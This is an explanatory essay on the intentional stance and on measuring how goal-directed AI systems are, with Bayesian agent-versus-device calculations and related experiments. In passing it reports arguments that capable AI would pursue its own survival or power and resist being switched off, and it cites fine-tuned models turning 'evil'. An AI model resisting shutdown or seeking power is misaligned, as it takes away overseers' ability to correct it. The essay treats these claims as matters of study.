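# Observer-relative accounts of how goal-directed an AI is

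## What it means to treat an AI as having goals

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. People attribute goals to each other, to animals and now to AI systems. They say, for example, that a coding agent "wants" the tests to pass or that a chatbot "is trying" to please. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what such remarks mean. One influential answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). On this view, saying that an AI has goals means that an observer predicts it better by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The observer is whoever or whatever models the system. Observers differ in background knowledge and computing power, so they may also differ over which systems are worth describing in this way.

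Suppose a company sets an AI agent to repair a faulty program. The agent tries a fix, the tests fail, and it tries another. One engineer says the agent wants to finish the task. A colleague answers that it wants nothing and only computes outputs from inputs. Both expect it to try a third fix if the second fails.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, explain their use of "wants" in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*. They say an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes and adapting when obstacles come up. Such an AI may have no feelings at all. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied to the book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation,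 and writes that "all it does is follow its instructions". He argues that if an AI seems to pursue goals, that is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency.

This dispute is partly about words. Dennett pointed out that a person playing against a chess computer can speak of its beliefs and desires or its "information-store and goal-specifications", and will make the same calculation and predictions either way. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry suggests that the word "goal" covers two things: the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across contexts and include an impulse towards self-preservation, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. Someone can deny that an AI has such drives and still accept that it has such targets. But the two engineers may also disagree about something that wording can't settle, such as what the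 agent would do if somebody tried to switch it off halfway through the job.

### The three stances

Dennett's account starts from the different ways a person might predict a chess computer's next move. A person taking the *physical stance* predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. For the computer, this would mean tracing electrical energy through the whole machine until it prints a move, which would work in principle but would be hopelessly laborious. People take this stance towards computers mainly when something has broken ("it isn't plugged in").

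An observer who takes the *design stance* predicts what a system will do from what it was designed to do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction holds only while the clock works as designed. To predict what it would do if pumped full of liquid helium, the observer has to go back to physics.

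An observer who takes the *intentional stance* predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. The observer works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. By Dennett's account, the best chess computers were already too complex in 1971 for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. This method is imprecise, but in a typical position it narrows a great many legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen, which is far better than guessing. The same person can also use different stances for different purposes, taking the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program,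 and the physical stance when repairing it.

An observer cannot infer what a system believes without assuming something about what it wants, or the reverse. A dog that heads for the kitchen probably believes there is food there, but only if we assume it wants food. That kind of assumption is usually safe with animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with language models, where researchers do not agree on which drives to attribute, if any. An observer of a language model therefore has to guess its beliefs and goals together, and many different pairs will fit the same behaviour.

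In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) consider how useful the intentional stance is for a given system. They use three examples from Dennett to compare mechanical descriptions with goal-based ones, leaving the design stance aside.

Newtonian physics directly predicts the parabola that a falling stone follows. An observer who said that the stone wants to reach the ground would still have to explain why it takes that curve and no other, so attributing a goal to the stone adds work without improving the explanation.

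A thermostat is a borderline case because a description of its mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") is about as simple as a description of its goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting").

The remaining example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program for playing the board game Go. This neural network can play at a high level without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The goal-based description is that it wants to win at Go.

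That last description, "it wants to win", is short only for an observer who knows the rules of Go and can work out which moves are strong. Anyone else can predict almost nothing from it. The example also shows that the stance assumes little about a system's internals, since the network simply maps a board position to a move.

Accurate prediction is not enough to justify a goal attribution, however. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put always comes true, but everyone already knew it would and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. The attribution therefore has no *predictive payoff*, which is how much better an observer predicts a system with a goal attribution than without one.

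### Terms for measuring the payoff

To measure how much attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behavior, researchers need the concepts of a policy and a utility function. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A thermostat's policy might be to heat with probability 1 below 20 degrees and with probability 0 otherwise. A *utility function* represents a goal by assigning numbers to outcomes, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in Go. To predict how a Go program will play, an observer must also assume how competently it pursues the win. The utility function and this assumption together yield a policy, which the observer can compare with the program's actual moves.

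The *model class* is the set of candidate descriptions an observer allows when explaining behaviour. An observer who considers only "it wants to win" and "it wants to lose" will never discover that a Go program is trying to win by the largest possible margin. The *prior* is the probability an observer gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Orseau and colleagues, for instance, start with a probability of one half that a system is an agent and one half that it is a mechanical device.

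Evidence then shifts these probabilities, and a common unit for it is the *nat*, which is based on natural logarithms. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by about 2.7. Take a robot that can move in four directions on a grid. An observer with no idea what it is doing gives each direction a probability of 0.25. Another observer supposes that it is heading for its charger and gives 0.9 to the one direction that leads there. Whenever the robot moves that way, the charger hypothesis gains

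ln(0.9 / 0.25) ≈ 1.28 nats

over random movement. Five such moves in a row bring 6.4 nats and multiply the odds by about 600. An observer who began with even odds is now nearly certain, while one who began at a million to one against still thinks the charger hypothesis very unlikely.

The result depends just as much on the rival description. If the charger lies due east, "it keeps going east, nine times out of ten" predicts those five moves exactly as well, so mentioning a goal does not improve the prediction. To tell the two hypotheses apart, someone would have to move the charger or put a wall in the way.

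### Prediction, inner workings and new situations

The question of whether an AI has a goal combines at least three questions: whether attributing the goal to the system predicts its behaviour well, whether the attribution describes something in the system, and whether it will hold in new situations. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others.

An experiment by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, bears on all three. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. On the smallest grids, seven squares by seven, 97.3 per cent of its moves lay on a shortest route. That share was 78.7 per cent on grids of fifteen by fifteen and 66.6 per cent on the most maze-like grids. "It is trying to reach the goal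 square" therefore predicts the model's moves well, though less well as the task gets harder. We cannot tell from the moves alone whether the model pursues the goal less consistently on hard grids or is just bad at mazes.

Arghal and colleagues used probes, small models that learn to read information from a neural network's internal activations. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with about 70 per cent of the squares correct. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, the researchers could not show that the recovered map drove the moves, because altering the activations changed the model's choices only when they intervened at every layer at once.

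Writers disagree about how much successful prediction reveals about the inside of a system. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if one takes Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is at least good evidence that they really are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues, by contrast, that although language models invite such descriptions, this should not be mistaken for evidence that they have beliefs or desires. Dennett held that the patterns in behaviour are real. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, by the pseudonymous jbkjr (2021), stresses that he treated the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces them as separate and empirical, and thought one could doubt it while accepting that the patterns in behaviour are real.

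An AI's inner workings sometimes matter less in practice than one might expect. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the idea that chatbots have an instinct for self-preservation, but warned in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

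Researchers call a change between the situations in which they observed a system and those in which it now acts a *distribution shift*. When Arghal and colleagues rotated or mirrored their grids, or swapped the start and the goal, the model did about as well as before. They also tried grids containing a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and when it strayed from a shortest route, three quarters of those moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned the usual link between keys and progress in games. An observer who had watched it only on plain grids would have had no reason to expect it to go towards the key.

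The essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* illustrates the point with human evolution. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that they were acting to maximise their genetic fitness, and that description would have fitted for a very long time. It stopped fitting when humans invented birth control, because they had been pursuing good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, which happened to add up to fitness in the ancestral environment. A chess program raises a similar doubt about the scope of a goal. Assuming that it wants to win is an excellent way to predict its next move, but doesn't help predict that it will do nothing if the opponent tips over the board.

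These distinctions matter for AI risk because many of the arguments start from the claim that a system has a goal, and typically conclude that it will resist interference or seek power. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) calls goal-directedness "a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI". In one version of the argument, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner whose work helped found modern AI, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and so will pursue survival even if nobody asked it to. Other versions replace survival with money, computing power or political influence, on the grounds that these help with almost any goal.

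## Dennett's view that goals are real patterns seen from a stance

On Dennett's view, an AI's goals can be real even if saying that it has them only means that someone predicts it better by assuming them. *True Believers* starts from two views of belief that most people think are incompatible. On the first, whether a person believes there is milk in the fridge is an internal fact, like whether they have a virus, and outsiders can only make good guesses at it. On the second, it is more like whether the person has style or talent, which people tend to say depends on what you're interested in.

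Dennett thought each picture was half right. He held that beliefs, desires and goals are objective, but that someone can discern them only by using the intentional stance, and can confirm them only by checking how well the stance predicts behavior.

### Working out what a system ought to believe and want

The observer first assumes that the system is rational, then fills in its beliefs. Dennett's rule of thumb is to attribute all the truths that the system's experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. A guest at a party could work out the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, but forms no belief about it because he has no reason to care. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool also correctly believes that he is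 in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake.

An observer attributing desires to a person starts with basic ones such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the person believes to be a means to these. If the person can speak, the observer can attribute much more specific desires, such as a wish for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But Dennett warned that putting desires into words also forces people to be more definite than they were before they spoke, like a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. Anyone who forgets this will easily come to think of desires as sentences stored in the head. That mistake is easier to make with chatbots than with most systems, since nearly everything they do is produce text.

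An observer who makes predictions this way also has to allow for the system's limits. The observer starts by assuming an ideal agent, one that believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, and then revises downwards because real systems fall short. With a weak chess program, the observer might at first expect the best move, then notice that the program misses traps more than four moves deep, and from then on expect it to fall into them.

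Enough revision of this kind could make any behaviour look rational. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies that an interpretation can still fail if defending it takes increasingly silly excuses. His example is someone who insists that a woman mistook a gun's bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates and so didn't believe it was loaded.

### The Martian who needs only physics

An observer with enough computing power could predict people without the intentional stance, and Robert Nozick based an objection on this. Suppose Martians arrive who are so intelligent that people seem as simple to them as thermostats do to engineers. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by calculating how the particles that make up Wall Street will move, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. If having beliefs just means that the intentional stance is the best way to predict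 you, people seem to have beliefs only relative to observers as limited as themselves.

Dennett answered that these Martians would predict everything and still miss a real pattern in the world. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians foresee the exact motion of the broker's fingers and the exact vibration of the vocal cords. But they don't see that this broker, or a different one, could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and that the market would have carried on in the same way.

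A Martian might reply that it can calculate all those alternatives too. It would then find that a huge and physically diverse collection of movements leads to the same result. But to say what these movements have in common, it would need a category such as "ways of ordering 500 shares", which already describes what brokers are trying to do.

Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A phone rings in a kitchen, and both listen as Mrs Gardner tells her husband to pick up some wine, since he is coming home early with his boss. The human predicts from the call that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only by tracking vast numbers of physical interactions, including the braking that avoids a collision at a junction five miles away. The human succeeds without knowing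 anything about the junction, which would look like magic to a Martian without the intentional stance.

Dennett admitted that this story has a flaw, since a Martian that enters a contest already treats its opponent as someone who believes the prediction and wants to win. He thought the flaw supported his case, because any being that observes, predicts and communicates has to take the intentional stance at least towards itself. The Martians must therefore have the idea of the stance, even if they fail to apply it to people.

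### Patterns as short descriptions

All this depends on there being a pattern for the Martians to miss. Dennett took his test for a real pattern from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. He printed six images, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, and then adding varying amounts of random noise. In one image the bars are almost perfect, and in another the noise has wiped them out.

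Suppose someone wants to send a friend an exact copy of one of these images. They can list every dot, which takes 900 bits, one per dot. This list is called the *bit map*, and it works for any image. They can send the cleanest image with a much shorter message that gives the rule and then the few dots that break it. By Dennett's test, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has found that description or could find it.

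A little information theory shows how noise eats up the saving. If each dot has a probability p of being the wrong colour, the shortest possible list of exceptions needs on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot. For 900 dots that comes to about 73 bits when 1 per cent of them are wrong, 422 bits at 10 per cent and 730 bits at 25 per cent. The rule itself adds a small fixed cost. So at 25 per cent noise the bars are still a real pattern, but mentioning them saves less than a fifth of the message. At 50 per cent the exceptions alone take 900 bits and the bars are gone.

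Often nobody needs an exact copy, so the sender can just say "five black bars" and accept that some dots will be wrong. How much error to accept for the sake of brevity depends on what the description is for. Dennett gives the example of two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many misses. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but has to work much harder for each prediction. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, or richer, because he can place more bets. Dennett holds that Jones's pattern and Brown's are both real.

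Attributing a goal is usually more like Jones's method. To show how much this can simplify prediction, Dennett used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid without error. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so one could in principle play chess. By one estimate, it would take about ten trillion cells.

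An observer who knew only the rule would have to update trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps to learn the computer's next move. One who knew that it was playing chess, and which groups of cells stood for which moves, could work out a likely move without a machine. That prediction might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break the computer. The example is useful because nothing in the grid is hidden. An observer who never considers the wish to win faces a hopeless amount of arithmetic, even though that wish isn't something that exists in addition to the cells.

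But even the bars pass the test, so a short description of a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system has a goal. To show that, as with the robot and its charger, mentioning the goal has to shorten the description more than a plain rule about direction would.

### What depends on the observer

People who discuss Dennett often conflate three claims: that observers invent goals, that goal attributions are relative to observers, and that there is a fact about how well an attribution predicts behavior for a given observer.

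Some of Dennett's writing makes goals sound like inventions. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus among philosophers that, strictly speaking, there are "no such things as beliefs, desires, or other intentional phenomena", only a way of talking that we can't do without. Four years later, though, he contrasted the intentional stance with astrology. Astrologers also see an elaborate system of patterns in events, but Dennett remarks that no one has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others. If observers made goals up, bets based on goals would do no better than bets based on astrology.

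Dennett accepted that attributions are relative to observers in one respect. Suppose two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of what she believes and wants agree on most points, and each allows for some errors. Brown's account predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's doesn't. Even if she does, this doesn't settle whose account is correct, because Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, and their long-run records may be equally good. Dennett held that in such a case no deeper fact would show which account gives Ella's real beliefs. He contrasted this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that rival interpretations are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature, whereas Brown's and Jones's accounts make different predictions.

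The two engineers watching the AI agent could likewise predict its everyday work equally well and still disagree about whether it would let someone switch it off.

Dennett wrote that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free, but that the facts about its success or failure "are perfectly objective". Once we fix what an observer knows and how much they can calculate, how well an attribution predicts doesn't depend on their opinion of it.

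AI researchers sometimes go further than Dennett. jbkjr concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only about how well the stance models it from a given observer's point of view. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the idea by saying that humans may not look like agents to superintelligent Martians. Dennett also considered such Martians, but he concluded that people would still have beliefs and the Martians would have overlooked them. He thought it intolerable that a thing could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.

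The more relative version is easier to turn into a measurement, because a researcher can specify an observer and calculate how much the stance improves that observer's predictions. Dennett's own version requires the pattern to exist regardless of who is looking, and he intended the comparison with the bit map to establish that.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle, a long-standing critic of Dennett, rejected prediction as the test of whether something has goals. He divided the features of the world into intrinsic and observer-relative ones. The mass of a lump of metal is intrinsic because the metal has it whatever anyone thinks, but being a paperweight is observer-relative because the metal is one only if people use it that way.

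In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle applied a similar distinction to desires. A thirsty person really wants water, whereas calling a lawn thirsty means only that it behaves in some ways as if it wanted water. Searle argued that if behaving as if were enough, everything in the universe would have a mind. Water running downhill, for example, would want to reach the bottom, since it finds the easiest route there. He thought that even being a computer was observer-relative, and said that on a loose enough reading, the molecules in the wall behind him were running the word processor WordStar. On this account, a computer has goals only because people interpret it that way.

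*True Believers*, published a decade earlier, already contains a reply. Dennett describes an electrician who said that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Dennett agreed that this was a dubious case of wanting. But he thought that anyone who tried to separate systems that really have desires from those we merely treat as having them would either never finish or have to draw the line arbitrarily.

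Dennett preferred to start with a thermostat and improve it. The same simple device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its states concern heat in particular. He then imagined adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt and fewer ways to interpret its states, until in practice only one interpretation works. Dennett saw no single point between thermostats and people at which a system's states start to be about something in particular.

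Searle could answer that an improved thermostat still gets its goals from the engineers who built it. Dennett took up this point in a 1987 essay, *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. He imagined someone who wants to survive frozen for several centuries and builds a robot to house and protect their capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder never thought of. If the robot's goals still belong to its builder, he argued, then human goals are derived in the same way, because natural selection built people as machines for preserving genes.

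Treating a pattern as a short description handles the wall and the stream well. To read WordStar into the wall, someone would need a dictionary linking the movements of molecules to steps of the program, and that dictionary would be at least as long as a record of the program running. Millhouse (2021), who thinks it is unclear how much realism Dennett's account commits him to, suggests that a physical system contains a pattern well when a short program can interpret the system as having it. The wall does poorly on this test because the program would have to include the dictionary. The stream is like the falling stone, because saying that it wants to reach the bottom does not help predict what it will do.

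Searle tied real desires to consciousness, and how briefly someone can describe a system's behaviour does not settle whether the system is conscious. This limit matters a great deal to someone asking whether an AI can suffer, but much less to someone who wants to predict its behaviour.

### Which entity has a language model's desires?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this tradition to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They start from *interpretationism*, which they define as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026). The "if and only if" makes this a strong claim, since successful prediction is then what it means to have a desire, not just evidence of one.

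Most philosophers reject Dennett's view, according to the philosopher David Chalmers. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes his weaker alternative, in which a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief. Someone who only wants to predict a chatbot's behaviour can do so just as well with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires as with real ones.

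The intentional stance does seem to help predict what language models will say. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asked ChatGPT about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that he had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and when Frankish asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. Someone who knows only that engineers built the system to hold conversations can predict that it will say something suitable. To predict the "no", you have to consider what the question means and what the system has said about the wedding. Frankish compares this with a chatbot that speaks a language you don't know, where you could be sure that its replies would be appropriate but have no idea what they would be.

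It is less clear what "the AI" refers to when one set of trained weights can serve many users at once, on computers in different cities. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that an interpretationist would choose an entity whose behaviour an observer can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The last condition matters because an observer who treated every reply as the work of a new agent could always find a desire to fit it, but would learn nothing about the next reply.

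Goldstein and Lederman deny that the model as a whole has beliefs and desires, because no set of beliefs and desires adequately predicts its behaviour. The same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a villain in another. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a program that was built on a language model and given an initial description, which included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. A different description would have given the same model a different goal.

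Another candidate is the hardware that runs the model. Frankish assumes this for convenience, but allows that there may be a case for something as short-lived as a single chat session. Hardware matches conversations badly. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a company may send consecutive messages in a conversation to servers in New York and Texas, and that a single chip can handle several conversations at once.

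Much of the literature favours the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. A conversation supplies a task and a body of information, so the instance's behaviour is much more coherent than the model's. However, some services switch models partway through a conversation, which changes the virtual instance. Chalmers prefers to identify the individual with the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

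The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. He argues that too little connects one step of the model's processing with the next for anything to persist through a conversation, and calls the character that users seem to meet a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over than the transcript. When Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, predicts what follows the 101st word or word fragment in a text, it draws on 64,000 channels of information from the 100 before it. A strict interpretationist could stay out of this dispute, because on that view the model has lasting desires if attributing them predicts the conversation well, however little connects the steps.

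A *persona* is a character a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant its developers train it to play. The same persona can appear in many conversations, so knowing it helps an observer predict conversations they have never seen. A persona's traits can also change together. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which researchers trained models further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the models began to act like an evil character in unrelated situations. They propose two views, one that ties a persona to a single conversation and another that ties it to the model, and rank both alongside the virtual instance as the strongest candidates.

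The evidence suggests that beliefs may belong partly to the instance and partly to the model. When Smolin and Wilder had models reason about the same case several times and then state a probability, about half of the variation in the answers was associated with the reasoning that preceded them. But answers that followed one line of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another.

The entity we attribute a goal to affects how long the goal lasts and how far it spreads. If a desire to finish a task belongs to one conversation, it normally ends when the conversation does. If it belongs to a persona, it could appear in thousands of conversations at once, and one bad round of training could alter it in all of them.

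## Computing the probability that a system is an agent

To measure the predictive benefit, an observer must first decide which system to watch. Orseau and colleagues assume that this choice has already been made. Their observer watches a clearly bounded system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step. The observer then calculates the probability that the system is an agent, using only the record of those inputs and outputs.

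In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem for grids of cells like the Game of Life. But as MacDermott and colleagues point out, that work did not include specific models of behaviour. Such a model is needed to calculate how likely a system with a given goal is to take a given series of actions. Orseau and colleagues later supplied models both for systems with goals and for systems without them.

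They call a system a *device* when the observer describes it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when the observer describes it by the function it optimises. They hold that every physical system can be described in both ways. The calculation compares how well the two kinds of description predict what the system did.

### From rules and goals to a probability

The observer starts with a list of candidate devices. Each device d is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next output. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of the whole sequence of outputs y, given the inputs x. The observer doesn't know which rule is right, so each rule gets a weight w_d, which is its prior probability. The weights add up to 1, and the observer takes the weighted average:

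M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

Statisticians call this average a mixture. As the record grows, rules that have predicted well count for more, so the forecasts improve.

Agents take more work. The observer has to take a utility function u and a model of the environment, and work out which actions bring the most utility in the long run, with later utility counting for less. Suppose there are n possible actions and k of them tie for best. A perfectly rational agent would choose each of the best ones with probability 1/k. Real systems make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues add an error rate, ε:

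probability of each best action = (1 − ε) / k

probability of each other action = ε / (n − k)

AI researchers call a policy of this kind *ε-greedy*. The observer doesn't know the error rate either, and so averages over every value from 0 to 1, treating them all as equally likely. If there is exactly one best action at every step, and the system takes it B times in T steps, the average comes to

π_u(y | x) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, B) × 1/(n − 1)^(T − B)

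where C(T, B) is the number of ways to choose which B of the T steps were the good ones.

Suppose someone watches ten moves by the robot that can move in four directions. If all ten were the best moves for reaching its charger, the formula gives the sequence a probability of 1/11. If nine were, the probability is 1/330, and if only five were, it is about 1/670,000. Researchers usually report these probabilities as *negative log-likelihoods*, which here are 2.4, 5.8 and 13.4 nats, with lower values meaning better predictions. An observer who gave every direction a probability of 0.25 would score 13.9, so when only half the moves are right, the charger hypothesis predicts them only slightly better than guessing.

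The observer then averages over the candidate goals, just as with the devices:

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

That leaves two mixtures, each with a prior of one half. Orseau and colleagues assume that one or the other explains the behaviour, and nothing else does. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x))

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) turn a probability into odds. When "agent" and "device" each have a prior probability of one half, the priors cancel and the odds of "agent" against "device" are the ratio of the two likelihoods, M_g / M_d. In nats, the evidence for "agent" is the device's negative log-likelihood minus the agent's.

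### Four balloons in a maze

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a yellow triangle that could move up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls. The grid also had four balloons at fixed positions, colored red, green, blue and magenta. The triangle had no program of its own. The researchers made it follow various paths and calculated the probability that it was an agent for each one.

They allowed four goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. Reaching the balloon was worth 1 and everything else was worth 0. For each goal they worked out the best moves from every square.

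A device in this world reacts to two things, its last move and whatever is in the cell ahead, which can be empty or contain a wall or one of the balloons. That makes 24 combinations. A rule that assigns one move to each combination can do so in 4²⁴ ways, or about 280 trillion. The observer doesn't have to try them one at a time, because with a uniform prior the average reduces to counting. The probability of a move in a given combination is

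(times it has made that move here + 1) / (times it has been here + 4)

On the first visit, each direction gets a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move on all six earlier visits, that move gets a probability of 7/10.

Suppose the robot goes east ten times across open floor, with the same combination of last move and empty cell each time, and there is one charging point due east and three due west. The device mixture gives those ten moves a probability of 1/286. In the agent mixture, their probability is 1/11 if the goal is the eastern charging point. That was one of four equally likely goals, so the total is almost exactly 1/44. The probability of "agent" is therefore 286/330, or about 0.87. The agent mixture gives the moves a higher probability because it had only four possible goals. The habit of going east also predicts the moves perfectly well, but the observer had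 to learn it from a very large set of possible habits.

The table gives the negative log-likelihoods that Orseau and colleagues found for four of their paths.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds, from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | more than 200 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | nearly 100,000 to 1 for agent |
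| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The triangle circled for 25 steps. An observer who assumed that it was trying to reach a balloon did worse than one who gave every direction a probability of 0.25, which would have scored 34.7 nats. The device mixture did far better, because a circling triangle keeps returning to the same few combinations and making the same moves in them.

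On the path to the magenta balloon, the goal-based description scores better by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats. The odds are therefore e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, and the probability of "agent" is 0.999. Although the triangle took the fastest route, the goal-based score isn't close to zero, because the observer had to find out which of the four balloons it was heading for and how error-prone it was, and lost another 0.69 nats wherever two directions were equally good. Orseau and colleagues note that this path can also be described fairly simply as the behavior of a device, which narrows the margin.

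The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent by 11.49 nats. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon, which makes up for the detours.

For the 100 random moves, blind guessing would have scored about 139 nats, and both mixtures did slightly worse. The best-fitting agent would have had an error rate of about 0.6. The calculation still gives "device" a probability of 0.92, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability between "agent" and "device".

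The researchers also had the triangle follow the walls, and the calculation classified it as a device. They remark that the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls, but that this impression fades once someone describes its behavior with the rule "turn when there is a wall in front". That seems right, but avoiding walls was not one of the four permitted goals, so the calculation compared the rule only with the goal of reaching a balloon. On another path the triangle changed its target partway, so the observer needed a prior that allowed for changes of goal.

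### What the probability means

A probability of 0.999 reflects how strongly the evidence favours "agent", not how agentic the system is. In the blue balloon case, the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, yet the odds in favour of "agent" were about a hundred times higher than for the direct run to the magenta balloon. If the probability measured how efficiently or single-mindedly a system pursues its goal, the direct run would have scored higher. Evidence accumulates with every informative move, so a clumsy system watched for a long time can get a higher probability than an efficient one watched briefly.

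The odds are easier to understand in terms of Dennett's gamblers. Suppose two people start with a pound each and bet on every move the triangle makes, at the same fair odds. One divides all her money among the four directions according to the device mixture, and the other according to the agent mixture. When the triangle reaches the magenta balloon, the second gambler has about 940 times as much money as the first. On the random path, both would have done worse than someone who always divided the money equally, and the 0.92 means only that the first would have lost less than the second.

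Using Bayes' rule here is slightly odd, because people normally use it to choose between hypotheses that can't both be true, such as whether a patient has measles or an allergy. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, emphasise that a mechanical description of a system and a description in terms of goals and beliefs are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. AlphaGo's policy network is a long list of weights, whether or not it is also useful to say that it wants to win. If the calculation gave it a 99 per cent probability of being an agent, this would not imply a 1 per cent probability that it was a device instead.

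In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues call the probability that a system is an agent subjective, and say that it takes into account the observer's biases and background knowledge. They ask how much sense it makes for a particular observer to call the system an agent or a device. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw a similar conclusion about measures of goal-directedness in general. In their view, these measures indicate only how well a formal model fits the system.

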